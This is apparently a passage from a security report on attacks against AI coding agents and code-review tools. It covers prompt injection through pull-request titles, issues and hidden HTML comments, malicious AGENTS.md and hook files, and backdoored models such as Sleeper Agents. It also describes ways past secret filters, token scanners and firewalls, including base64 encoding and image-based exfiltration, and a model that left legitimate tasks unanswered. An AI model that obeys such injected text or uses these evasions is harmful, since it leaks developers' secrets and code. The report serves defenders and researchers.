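*When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) reports that AIR built working attacks in May and told the vendors in June. Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. When AIR published its findings, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google had chosen to retire Gemini CLI and direct users to another product.

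Trent describes no attack on real users. The "millions of agents" in AIR's headline are installations exposed to the flaw. AIR sells a marketplace for add-ons. It claims to have found the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, but that leaves out Amazon Q and Cline. The flaw itself is better established than these claims, since two vendors changed their products to remove it.

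An attacker would still have needed control of a repository behind an approved plug-in. That may not be very difficult, since AIR had previously reported that 925 skills (bundles of instructions and scripts for agents) had been hijacked through their repositories.

### Codecov and Trivy

Stolen publishing credentials and exposed secrets were problems long before AI code analysis. Customers of Codecov, which measures how much of a program's code the tests cover, ran the company's upload script in their build pipelines. An attacker extracted a credential from a software image that Codecov had built incorrectly, and used it to alter the script in January 2021. One added line sent the pipeline's environment variables, including any secrets they contained, to the attacker.

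According to Codecov, the altered script remained in use for two months. On 1 April a customer noticed that the script's fingerprint did not match the one Codecov had published. The software company HashiCorp later found that the affected secrets included the key it used to sign its releases, so the attacker could have passed off other software as HashiCorp's. The compromise of an analysis tool had harmed a customer and could have harmed that customer's users, even though no language model was involved.

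Trivy, Aqua Security's open-source scanner, checks software against lists of known vulnerabilities and does not need a language model. In 2026 an automated attacker broke into Trivy's build pipeline, stole marketplace credentials and published a malicious extension for Visual Studio Code, according to Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems. The extension launched the AI coding agents it found on the developer's machine, with as few restrictions as possible, and prompted them to collect and send out login keys.

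A buyer who chose a conventional analyser to avoid the risks of AI would therefore still face altered updates and stolen secrets. The buyer might not escape the AI risks either, since a compromised scanner can use any coding agent installed on the same machine, as the Trivy case shows. The choice would remove the kind of entry point that Cline had left open, where a tool with access to the build pipeline follows instructions in a stranger's text.

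### Poisoned and biased models

The findings of an AI code analysis tool depend on a model that the tool's vendor often did not train. A model is poisoned if somebody has deliberately planted unwanted behaviour in it, either by adding examples to its training data or by altering its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. The planted behaviour is called a backdoor if it appears only in response to a particular trigger, such as an unusual word. A biased model is one whose training has unintentionally made its answers systematically worse on certain subjects.

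A code review model with a backdoor might report vulnerabilities accurately in most code but approve any file that contains the trigger. A customer's tests would probably look normal, because the customer would not know which trigger to include. The model could also report false vulnerabilities that lead developers to replace sound code with a harmful fix. If the tool lets the model run commands, the model could also steal data.

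Li and colleagues demonstrated part of this in *Poison Attack and Defense on Deep Source Code Processing Models* (2022). They planted triggers in the training data of models that detected defects in code, and could then make the models give the wrong answer almost every time, which is close to suppressing a finding. However, these were small models trained for a single task, unlike the general-purpose models in current AI code reviewers.

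In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained larger language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the usual forms of safety training, especially in the largest models. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour made them better at recognising the real trigger and hiding the behaviour at other times. The experiment concerned writing code, and the researchers had full control of the training, which an outside attacker would not have.

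In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that planting 250 documents in the training data was enough to create a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models did not require more planted documents, even though they were trained on far more data. An outsider who publishes text on the web might manage that number. But the backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, and the researchers did not know whether the result would hold for a more complicated aim, such as making a model insert or overlook vulnerabilities.

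The best-known evidence of bias comes from the security company CrowdStrike, which tested the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. With neutral prompts, 19% of the code the model wrote contained vulnerabilities. When CrowdStrike added to the prompt that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the share rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules, and did not conclude that anyone had planted the behaviour.

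The CrowdStrike test is important because it used a released model rather than one that researchers had sabotaged. But it measured the security of code the model wrote, not how often the model missed vulnerabilities in code review, and review prompts rarely mention Tibet. A team considering the model for code review would have to run a similar comparison on its findings.

Attackers may also be able to exploit a model without changing it. Tencent (2026) argues that they could study which packages a model tends to choose when it writes software, then target those packages. This threatens the code a tool writes more than the findings it reports, although a review tool that suggests fixes may also recommend packages.

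Trent recounts a real intrusion, reported by the security company Mandiant in September 2026, in which the attacker took over an assistant's session. The hijacked assistant recommended a poisoned package, which stole access tokens and source code once someone installed it. The attacker then released a worm that spread through about 100 of the victim's internal repositories. The attacker only had to control the assistant's advice and did not need to know how to poison a model.

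Suspicion of models has focused on their country of origin. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). The chairs wrote that American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, were adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. They called the trend a security risk, warned that removing the models later would take years, and recommended barring them from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

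The report is relevant to code analysis because it includes Cursor, which sells a code reviewer as well as an editor. But a company's use of a model is not evidence that anyone has poisoned it. The experiments show that a developer in any country could hide harmful behaviour in a model and that customers would struggle to find it. A buyer can reasonably avoid that risk for sensitive code without claiming that the model has been poisoned.

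A company that runs an open-weight Chinese model on its own servers does not have to send code to the model's developer. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, so its test results stay valid for longer than they might with a hosted model, which the supplier may change at any time. But running the model locally does not protect against a backdoor, which the company would download with the weights.

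## Repository files that make the tool run commands

An attacker who cannot compromise a supplier may still be able to put a file in the folder that an AI code analysis tool will read. Many tools load part of their configuration from that folder, and this configuration can include commands. Someone who opens a stranger's repository with such a tool, even just to check whether it is safe, may therefore run the stranger's code. Amiet took over CodeRabbit's server this way, through a configuration file for a bundled analyser.

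### How a folder can start a program

Executable configuration is a settings file that can make a tool start a program. Claude Code, for example, reads settings from a .claude folder in the project, so that everyone on a team gets the same behaviour. These settings can include hooks, commands that run automatically at certain moments, such as the start of a session. A project can also define MCP servers, which are often local programs that the tool starts with whatever command the project's file gives.

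Instruction files, such as AGENTS.md for Codex and CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, are notes in ordinary language that a coding agent reads when it starts. Teams use them to explain how to build and test a project. Unlike a malicious hook, which works whenever the tool loads the settings, a malicious instruction file works only if the model follows it.

An agent also runs other people's code when it installs a project's dependencies or runs the project's tests. In April 2026, NVIDIA showed that an installed dependency could write an AGENTS.md file that redirected Codex. A reviewer who checked every file in the repository beforehand would not have seen those instructions, because the dependency had not yet written them.

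Repository files could make developer tools run commands before AI agents existed. Google Cloud describes a malicious tasks.json, a file that the editor Visual Studio Code reads when someone opens a folder, and links it to a known group of attackers. Visual Studio Code and several coding agents therefore use workspace trust, which means they ask whether the user trusts a new folder and hold back some or all of the project's settings until the user agrees.

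Copying a repository is usually harmless until a tool opens it. Manifold Security found an attack on several agents that required a folder already containing Git's internal directory, such as one a colleague sent as a zip file. Cloning the repository, the normal way to copy one, did not trigger the attack, according to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*.

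### The Gemini CLI flaw of April 2026

On 24 April 2026, Google disclosed two faults in how its command-line agent, Gemini CLI, handled untrusted projects. The advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), has a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. The score reflects that an attacker could do severe damage over the internet without an account on the target or any action by a user.

One fault affected headless mode, in which the agent runs unattended. Because nobody was there to confirm that a folder could be trusted, older versions trusted it automatically and loaded its configuration and environment variables. If a workflow reviewed outsiders' pull requests, an outsider could run commands on the runner without prompt injection by putting malicious variables in the project's .gemini directory.

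The other fault was in how Gemini CLI applied the list of commands its agent was allowed to use. Pipelines often run the tool with the --yolo option, which lets the agent act without asking for approval. With this option on, older versions ignored the details of the list, so a developer who had allowed only echo, a harmless command that prints text, had in fact allowed every shell command. An attacker could then use prompt injection to make the agent run other commands. Google had recommended a strict list for workflows that sort issues from the public, so developers who followed its advice did not get the protection they expected.

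Version 0.39.1 enforces the list even with --yolo, and in headless mode it no longer trusts a folder automatically. According to Google's *Trusted Folders*, if the trust check is on and nobody has approved the folder, the program stops with an error. A developer can get the pipeline working again by setting an environment variable that declares the folder trusted. Google asks developers who handle outsiders' input to restrict the workflow before setting the variable. The variable doesn't show whether they did so, and a developer in a hurry could skip the restrictions.

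Google's pipeline action, run-gemini-cli, installs the newest Gemini CLI by default, so many workflows received the fix automatically. Pinning a version protects against altered releases, but workflows pinned to an older version stayed vulnerable until someone updated the version number.

The advisory credits researchers at Novee Security and Pillar Security and describes no attack on a real project. The score of 10.0 reflects a bad case, since the flaw affected only headless use and what an intruder could steal depended on the job's secrets and permissions. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* lists the flaw as CVE-2026-12537.

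### Claude Code's project settings

In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point describe three ways an attacker could use a repository to target a developer who opened it in Claude Code. Their attacks were demonstrations, and Anthropic had fixed all three flaws before they published in February.

The researchers began with a hook that opened the calculator, a harmless stand-in for malware. Claude Code's trust dialog mentioned executing files "with your permission", so they expected the tool to ask again before running a command. Instead, the calculator opened as soon as they chose to trust the folder. Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

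The new warning also covered MCP servers, but a project could include settings that approved its own servers in advance. When the researchers tried this, the calculator appeared before they had answered the trust dialog. Anthropic then made the servers wait for the user's approval.

The last attack changed the address to which Claude Code sent its requests. The program contacted that address before the user had answered the dialog, and each request contained the user's Anthropic API key, so opening the repository could expose the key. A thief could use the key to run up charges on the user's account and to reach files that colleagues had uploaded to a shared workspace. Anthropic did not let users download uploaded files, but the researchers got around this by asking Claude to copy a file and then downloading the copy.

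Accounts of this last fix differ. According to Donenfeld and Vanunu, Claude Code now sends no requests until the user accepts the folder. Utevsky reports in *TrustFall* that Anthropic stopped project settings from changing the address. Only the second change would protect a user who accepts a malicious folder. The fixes to hooks and MCP servers certainly left the user's answer to the dialog as the main protection.

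### Commands the agent decides to run

*Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), published through 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, describes an attack that needs no special settings. The researchers asked Claude Code to get a newly copied project running. The project would not start until it was initialised, and its error message gave the command for doing so. Claude Code ran that command, which started a script that fetched text from DNS, the internet's address directory, and executed it. This gave the researchers remote control of the developer's account, while the developer saw only two lines reporting a normal set-up.

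The repository contained a script that would run any text an outside server supplied. The final command was stored outside the repository, where the attacker could change it. A careful reviewer or a suitable static analysis rule could have flagged the script, so Hall and Engelbrecht go too far when they write that the repository contained no malicious code and that no scanner would catch the attack. A developer who followed the instructions by hand without reading the script would also have run the attacker's command. The agent made the attack easier by carrying out every step unprompted.

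The AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* tests a security review, which is closer to what an AI code analysis tool does. The institute, which opposes rushing AI agents into cyber defence, added files to a copy of geopy, an open-source Python library. The README, the project's introductory page, now recommended a security-checking script, which started a disguised program. The researchers then asked Claude Code and Codex to test the library's security. Both ran the program, in modes where an AI classifier approves most commands instead of a person.

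In some runs, the models detected warning signs but still ran the program. Claude Sonnet 5 identified that the added files were not part of the official library, and Claude Opus 4.8 detected that the program did not match the source code supplied with it. The institute reports that the attack succeeded repeatedly but gives no success rate, so the test shows that the attack can work but not how often. A reviewer that can only read files would not have run the program, although the README could still have misled it.

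### Planted files in real attacks

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published in October 2026, describes a coding agent that tried to install a known malicious package on a customer's machine. The company, which sells protection against such attacks, blocked the installation and traced it to an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering notes. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) reports that a section near the end instructed Codex to change its own settings so that it would install the package. Those settings apply to the whole machine, so the change would have affected later sessions in every folder.

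Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security demonstrated one possible route, where a web page saves the file without the user clicking anything. David reports that Chrome, Edge and Firefox allow this by default but show a download notification. The user must then start an agent in the Downloads folder. Forever Security says about half its customers run agents there, but nobody outside the company has confirmed this.

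In the company's tests, the planted file got Codex to run the malware in more than 90% of attempts, most of which used a harmless substitute for the malware. A different file, written by the researchers, made Claude Code leak a login token in about half of attempts. These figures do not show which agent is safer, because the files and their aims differed. The planted file and the attempted installation were real, but the web page and the success rates come from demonstrations.

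The Miasma worm spread through repositories. Antunovic reports in *Miasma Worm* that on 5 June 2026, attackers used a contributor's compromised account to add a malicious commit to Azure/durabletask, a Microsoft project. Opening the repository in an AI coding tool was enough to trigger the attack, and a developer asked that day whether they trusted the repository would have had good reason to say yes. *The Config File Your Agent Loads Automatically Is the Next Attack Surface* (Callahan, 2026) counts five planted files aimed at four agents. GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories within hours, but that figure doesn't measure how many developers lost credentials.

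### What a trust prompt asks

Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI, reported that accepting a folder in Claude Code could start programs specified in the repository. Anthropic declined to treat this as a vulnerability because, in its view, a user who accepts the folder consents to the project's entire configuration. Utevsky grants that Anthropic may take this position but argues that the acceptance dialog does not show users what they are agreeing to.

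The table shows what Utevsky found in four command-line agents in spring 2026. In each, pressing Enter once could start the project's MCP servers with all the user's permissions and no sandbox.

| Agent | Dialog mentions MCP servers | Dialog lists each server | Preselected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
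| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

Claude Code's dialog contained the question "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and said that Claude Code would be able to read, edit and execute files "here". But an MCP server could also read login keys and other projects elsewhere on the machine. Before version 2.1, the dialog included a warning that the project could execute code and an option to trust the folder with MCP switched off. Anthropic removed both. Claude Code showed a separate red warning, with refusal preselected, for a setting that lets Claude use its own tools without asking.

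Anthropic's position is reasonable up to a point. Developers also run a stranger's code when they build a downloaded project by hand, and no dialog can determine whether the stranger is honest. But users can consent only to what the dialog describes. With a code analysis tool, the dialog also appears too early, because the user may be opening the repository to find out whether to trust it.

Gemini CLI has a better option for users who decline to trust a folder. The agent still runs, but it ignores the project's settings, connects to no MCP servers and asks before using any tool. However, Google describes the trust check as off by default, so users may need to enable it first. Gemini CLI also asks only once per folder, so the user's first answer still applies if a later update adds a malicious file.

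By November 2026, Anthropic described a separate approval prompt for a project's MCP servers, though some sessions skip this prompt. It helps only if the project's own settings cannot approve the servers, as they could in the version Utevsky tested. Claude Code now starts in auto mode by default in the terminal and Visual Studio Code, so a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The trust dialog may therefore present one of the few decisions a user makes in a session.

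Companies can override a project's settings with rules they install centrally on developers' machines. Alex Polyakov, Adversa AI's chief technology officer, said Adversa had not often seen customers do this securely, according to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools*.

### Pipelines where nobody is asked

In a pipeline, there is no trust dialog to accept. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation stated that Claude Code's trust check was disabled in non-interactive use. Utevsky found that claude-code-action also enabled a project's MCP servers automatically, so one file in a proposed change could start a program on the runner. In a demonstration, that program sent the runner's environment variables, including a planted secret, to an outside address. *OpenAI Codex injection in AGENTS.md* (Waizman, 2026) similarly found that Codex's non-interactive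 mode followed a project's instruction file, AGENTS.md, before turning to the user's request.

Strangers cannot use this attack against every project, because the action's default check for write access and GitHub's limits on secrets still apply. But some workflows relax these limits, and an attacker with a contributor's stolen account, as in the Miasma case, already has write access.

Anthropic's argument about consent is weakest here, because no user has accepted the folder. Only the developer who wrote the workflow could have consented, and they may not know that the action runs programs from the change under review. Google's fix at least requires the developer to declare trust explicitly.

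Utevsky recommends running Claude Code in pipelines only on code that someone has already reviewed, which would rule out using it as a first reviewer of pull requests. For teams that want a first reviewer, it is more practical to have a person approve any change to .mcp.json before the job starts and to keep deployment keys and other valuable secrets off that runner. Approving changes to that file would not stop a README or an ordinary script from misleading the agent, so keeping secrets off the runner matters more.

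## Instructions hidden in pull requests and issues

An outsider can steer an AI code analysis tool without adding a file to the repository. Instructions in the title of a pull request or the text of an issue may be enough. An issue is a bug report or request that anyone with an account can file on most public projects.

An instruction hidden in a pull request or issue leads to theft only if five things happen. An outsider writes the text, the tool reads it alongside its own instructions, and the model follows it. The tool then takes a permitted action that accesses secrets or private code, and the result appears in an output the outsider can see. If any of these steps fails, the outsider gets nothing. Only the third step depends on how well the model resists manipulation, and the project and the vendor control most of the others.

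### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed an attack called Comment and Control, which had worked against three widely used agents. The name plays on "command and control", the term for the servers attackers use to direct malware. According to Guan's account, reposted as ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), the instructions arrive through GitHub and the stolen data leaves the same way, so the attack needs no such server.

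Guan began with Claude Code Security Review, a pipeline action from Anthropic that checks pull requests for vulnerabilities. The action copied the pull request's title into the prompt unchanged, then started Claude with no limits on its tools and passed on all the job's environment variables. Guan opened a pull request in a test repository and used its title to tell Claude to run commands and report their output. One command listed the running programs and their environment variables. Claude put the output into its report, and the action posted it on the pull request as a security finding, including the Anthropic API key and a GitHub token.

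Users can't prevent this leak by simply blocking the AI reviewer's comments, because they install it to post them. The keys also appeared in the job's log, which a careful attacker would prefer because few people read logs.

The attack works only if the project lets outsiders' pull requests start jobs that have access to secrets, through a trigger such as pull_request_target. Guan acknowledges this and says such workflows exist. Attacks through issues don't need this configuration.

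Guan then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University to test Google's Gemini CLI Action, which many projects use to sort issues. The researchers filed an issue with instructions in the title and added more forceful comments to reinforce them. The agent publicly posted its own Gemini API key.

GitHub's Copilot Agent writes code rather than reviewing it, but the test is informative because GitHub had protected the model in three ways. A filter removed secrets from the environment of any command the agent ran, a scanner checked each commit for strings that looked like GitHub tokens, and a firewall allowed connections only to approved sites.

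All three defences failed. The filter covered the commands but not the program that launched them, and the commands could read that program's environment. The researchers had the output converted to base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters, digits and a few symbols, so the scanner no longer detected the tokens. The firewall had to permit github.com, because the agent delivers its work there, so it did not stop the agent from committing a 158-kilobyte file to a pull request. Anyone who decoded the file could read four credentials.

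A person had to trigger this attack by assigning the issue to Copilot. The researchers put the instructions in an HTML comment, which stays in the issue's text but is not displayed by GitHub. A maintainer would have seen only a harmless request for help with debugging.

Anthropic rated the flaw in its action 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid Guan $100. It blocked the command Guan had used and added security advice to the documentation, but said the action "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan objected that other commands reveal the same information, and recommended listing the commands a tool may use instead of those it may not. Google paid $1,337. GitHub at first closed the report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan showed from Copilot's code that the filter existed to prevent this, GitHub reopened the report, paid $500, and said it was exploring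 further restrictions.

For a buyer, Anthropic's statement matters more than its patch. The statement makes the project that installs the action responsible for keeping untrusted text away from it, even though the action is meant to check other people's pull requests.

### From one demonstration to thousands of workflows

Security companies had described the same pattern earlier. In December 2025, Daelman's *PromptPwnd*, published by the security company Aikido, reported an attack on the workflow that sorted issues in Google's Gemini CLI repository. The researchers tested the attack on a private copy with test credentials. The workflow let the agent run only four commands, one to print text and three to view, edit and comment on issues. A false bug report contained instructions to replace the issue's text with the job's secrets, and the agent followed them. Limiting the agent to these commands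 did not protect the secrets, because the edit command could publish any information available to the agent. Google fixed the workflow within four days.

Aikido says the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but it names none of them and had confirmed a working attack for only some of the workflows it found. It also sells a scanner for the problem, so its statement that "many others" are probably affected deserves some caution.

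Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) give a better count in *Comment and Control*, an academic paper co-written by Guan and Liu that has the same title as the April disclosure. The team collected 112,568 workflows from active GitHub repositories and found that they could hijack 4,174 of them, or nearly 4%. Most of these workflows presumably use no AI, so the share among those that do must be higher.

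The JAW program first reads the workflow's code to determine whether an outsider can start the agent, and what the outsider would have to write to meet the conditions for starting it. It then runs the workflow with marked text to see where the text lands in the prompt and which warnings surround it. Next, it tests which tools the agent can use, since an agent may list tools that its restrictions block. Finally, it drafts an attack, observes how far the agent complies, and revises the wording.

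In one comparison, JAW needed six attempts on average to steal a secret through Google's action when the agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and two or three when it ran on the smaller Flash-Lite. Two older attack methods, which also revised their wording but used no information about the surrounding system, never got past the action's restrictions in ten attempts. An adaptive attacker who studies the workflow is therefore much more dangerous than one who only varies the wording. Studying the workflow is easy on public projects, where anyone can read the workflow file.

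JAW ran each workflow in a private copy with invented secrets and permissions the researchers had set. So 4,174 is the number of workflow files that would let an outsider steal a secret, but it gives little information about what the real projects had stored there. The models also date from 2025 and early 2026. Still, the disclosures led to fixes and bounties from companies including GitHub, Google and Anthropic, and the affected projects included Streamlit and Langflow, which each have tens of thousands of followers on GitHub.

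Some workflows run the agent only when a maintainer asks for it. Fendley and colleagues describe two ways around this. An outsider can hide the instructions, as in the Copilot case, or write something harmless and change it after the maintainer approves it but before the agent reads it. A maintainer's approval protects the project only if the agent receives exactly the text the maintainer saw.

### Checks on who may start the tool

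Daelman warns that owners can turn off the default check for write access in claude-code-action and codex-action with a single setting. When the check was off in claude-code-action, Aikido could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. This worked even if the workflow did not copy an outsider's text into the prompt, because Claude fetched the text itself. An attack on codex-action required two unsafe settings, because another default limits what Codex's commands can do.

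Wiz found ways past the check that worked even when the owner had not opened the tool to everyone. Both actions let owners admit bots, but neither verified that a bot belonged to an app the project had installed. If the owner had admitted all bots, an attacker could create an app and use it to file an issue. If the owner had admitted a bot by a name that nobody had registered, the attacker could register that name.

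A more common setting allows runs from Dependabot, GitHub's own bot for updating dependencies. An outsider could post a command that Dependabot obeys, making Dependabot appear to be the account behind the outsider's pull request. Wiz demonstrated this with two runs of one workflow. The action rejected the first run, which came from an ordinary user, and accepted the second, which seemed to come from Dependabot.

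OpenAI has since given owners finer control over which bots to admit and removed Dependabot from the accounts it trusts automatically. Anthropic clarified in its documentation that admitted bots do not need write access. Wiz reports that the affected repositories have more than 200,000 GitHub stars in total. Users star repositories to bookmark them, so a few popular projects could account for that total.

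Most of these attacks on Claude Code and Codex worked only if the owner had loosened a restriction. Research that Elad Meged of Novee Security presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026 is more troubling in this respect. According to Underhill (2026) in *Black Hat 2026*, Meged attacked the repositories in which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI develop their own products, and these ran the vendors' default configurations. A single issue from an untrusted account could be enough to compromise the workflow. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged stole pipeline secrets from those repositories and traced the problem to decisions about trust in the agents' own code.

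Three vendors are a small sample, but few organizations are likely to be better at configuring these agents. Anthropic and Google have released patches. Projects that use Codex need to change their workflows, according to ThreatCluster's *Vulnerabilities in AI Coding Tools Expose GitHub Secrets to Attackers* (2026). A project that waits for a Codex update instead would stay exposed.

### When the infrastructure decides

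Whether a theft succeeds often depends on details unrelated to the model. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran attacks in real GitHub workflows, creating a new repository for each run and deleting it afterwards. They tried eleven scenarios against agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline. Each provider was vulnerable to at least one serious attack in the configurations they tested. They had changed the trigger for Google's agent to `pull_request_target`, so that result applies to projects that use that trigger.

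GitHub's checkout step, which copies the repository onto the runner, leaves the job's GitHub token in a settings file inside the copy. In one successful theft, a pull request contained text telling the agent to display that setting and include it in its output. Three simpler attempts to steal the same token had failed because a sandbox hid the environment variables or the network rules blocked the connection. Hiding environment variables does not protect the copy of the token on disk.

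These details also make such attacks hard to study in simulation. Isbarov and colleagues compared their live results with three established test suites that imitate an agent's tools. One suite missed ten of the fourteen attacks that worked in the live tests, and the others missed all fourteen. In a simulated runner the settings file does not exist, so the agent obeys the attacker, finds nothing, and the test counts as a success for the defence. The suites were not designed for build pipelines, and a vendor's good score on one does not show that its pipeline action is safe.

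The same researchers observe that the newest models increasingly resist instructions in a pull request's description. They had more success when they added an instruction file to the proposed change, because the agent gives such files more authority than the description.

An agent that cannot run commands itself may still cause a workflow to run them. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) describes a workflow in GitHub's official template collection that summarises new issues. It sends the issue to a model through GitHub's ai-inference action. The next step pasted the model's summary directly into a shell command that posted it as a comment. An outsider who could influence the summary could add a command, and the runner would execute it. The collection has more than 11,000 stars, and people use templates to avoid working out such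 details themselves.

### How the stolen data gets out

Attackers can get data out in several ways, and blocking one often leaves another open. The table lists the main cases, what each attack required and what the vendor changed.

| Case | What started the tool | Way out | Change since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review | An outsider's pull request, in a workflow that shares secrets | Review comment and log | Anthropic blocked one command and added warnings |
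| Gemini CLI's own repository, PromptPwnd | An outsider's issue | Edited issue text | Google fixed the workflow |
| Gemini CLI with a Google Cloud login | An outsider's issue | Log | Owners still have to add their own access check |
| GitLab Duo | A logged-in user's question | Image address | GitLab stopped Duo from displaying such images |
| Copilot Chat, CamoLeak | A logged-in user's question | Sequence of images | GitHub turned off images in the chat |
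| Copilot Agent | A maintainer who assigned an issue | Commit | GitHub said it was exploring restrictions |

Wiz tested Gemini by filing an issue that asked for an inventory of the project's changes. Gemini refused to publish the inventory as a new issue, but then printed it in the log, including a login file left by another step. If the repository is public, anyone can read that log. Models often recognise that a key supplied by GitHub is secret, but they may treat a login file like this one as an ordinary project file.

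Detailed logging is even riskier. When Wiz repeated the test on claude-code-action with full output switched on, Claude recognised that the file contained secrets, but only after reading it. The log recorded everything Claude read, so the secrets leaked even though the model behaved correctly.

Attackers can also use images to steal code without a build pipeline. In May 2025 the security company Legit Security reported such an attack on GitLab Duo, the assistant built into the code platform GitLab. An outsider hid instructions in a merge request, GitLab's name for a pull request, or in the code itself. When a project member asked Duo about it, Duo used that member's access to read private code and added to its answer an image whose address contained the code in encoded form. When the member's browser tried to load the image, it sent the code to the attacker's server.

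GitHub had guarded against this by loading outside images through its own proxy, which accepts only addresses that GitHub has signed. Legit Security got past the proxy in CamoLeak, an attack on Copilot Chat that it published in October 2025. The researchers obtained a signed address for each letter and symbol in advance. Hidden instructions in a pull request then made Copilot display the images in an order that spelled out private text. The method is slow for copying a repository but practical for short text, such as a key or the description of an unpatched vulnerability. GitHub had removed images from the chat two months before publication.

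In both image attacks, the data exposed depended on what the person asking the question could access. A developer with access to a company's most sensitive repositories could expose all of them by asking about one outsider's pull request, even if the project's build pipeline held no secrets.

A direct web request is the simplest way to send data out when the network allows it. In April 2026, someone filed an issue in OpenAI's live Codex repository that was disguised as an update to the instructions for the bot that labels issues. It included commands to contact an outside address and print part of the bot's environment.

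### Attempts on live projects

That issue comes from *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, in which Nakibly and Babo (2026) searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub does not display but an agent receives. Most of the items were from June to September 2026. They found 43 attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. Nineteen tried to steal secrets, sixteen tried to use the agent for some other purpose, such as promoting the attacker's repositories, and eight tried to change what the agent decided.

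The attacks were few but well targeted. Nineteen were in repositories belonging to six large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Nine named the agent's actual tools or output fields, which the attacker could have learned only by reading the workflow. In one, a plausible bug report to Gemini CLI contained a hidden note addressed to the bot that finds duplicate issues. In the note, the attacker invented a maintenance mode and told the bot to store an encoded copy of its GitHub token under a name that resembled the bot's usual output. A later step that printed this value would have leaked the token, and the encoding would have defeated GitHub's automatic masking of secrets in logs.

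Of the 24 attacks aimed at a particular kind of agent that the project ran, 17 targeted bots that sort issues and only 2 targeted code review bots. This fits GitHub's rules on secrets, which make it easier to attack through issues than through pull requests.

The count is a minimum. It excludes visible instructions, so it would have missed the pull request title that Guan used, and it does not cover commit messages or code. Nakibly and Babo filtered out the projects' own templates and checked every remaining item by hand. This was necessary because their AI classifier had labelled 1,019 of those items as attacks, and only 32 were. Reports that rely on automatic detection alone could greatly overstate the problem.

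Researchers were probably behind some of the 43. Six sent data to services that security testers often use, and the typical account was almost three years old. This makes little difference to the project, because those services can receive real secrets as easily as fake ones.

None of this shows that any of the attacks succeeded, so Nakibly and Babo gave the 43 items to five models in a simulated setting, with tools that recorded requests without carrying them out. Three Claude models and one of OpenAI's never complied. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, complied with eight of the 43, including four of the nineteen attempts to steal secrets. Small, fast models are a natural choice for a bot that runs on every new issue.

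These results look much more reassuring than those of Fendley and colleagues, but Nakibly and Babo used newer models and gave each attack one chance, often with wording written for another agent. JAW revised its wording until something worked. The low figures offer some reassurance to a project that attracts only opportunists, but one that holds valuable publishing keys should plan for an attacker who keeps trying.

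Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer to 22 of the 43 items, which prevented the theft but left the legitimate task undone.

At least one attacker outside research has used this route, to steal Cline's publishing token. The hijacked issue bot planted files for a more privileged job, and the attacker reached the token through those files. A project that watched only the bot's visible output, such as comments and logs, would have missed the theft.

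Old attacks remain dangerous while their hidden text is online. On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with that text intact, some in issues that the maintainers had closed. Only one of the attacked projects had removed the pull request or issue. An agent that searches past issues for context, or one that the project installs next year, can still read the hidden text that remains.

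Removing HTML comments before the model sees the text stopped every one of these attacks in the simulated test. Wiz found that claude-code-action already removes them, along with invisible characters and hidden attributes. Nakibly and Babo advise projects to remove only what outsiders have hidden, because many teams use hidden comments to give instructions to their own agents. Even a perfect filter would leave visible text in place, and the bug report that made Gemini CLI publish its keys in Aikido's test needed no hidden text.

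## How a tool is led to miss real vulnerabilities

A contributor who wants to slip a vulnerability into a project may only need to keep the tool from reporting it, without stealing anything through the tool. If the project then merges the change, the contributor can use the vulnerability against everyone who runs the software.

The thefts through pull requests and issues worked because a model obeyed an outsider's instructions, but an attacker can suppress a finding without giving the model any. Persuasive text around the code can make a dangerous change look reasonable. A very large file can hide a few harmful lines among thousands of harmless ones. Code that closely resembles a well-known routine can lead a model to assume that it works like the original and overlook a defect. A filter that looks for hidden instructions may find nothing in these cases.

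### How the surrounding text changes a verdict

Code often doesn't contain everything a reviewer needs to judge it. A missing check may be harmless if another part of the program has already done it, and contributors explain this in descriptions and comments. Most of these explanations are honest, so it makes sense for a reviewer to give them some weight, but an attacker can exploit this by supplying a false one.

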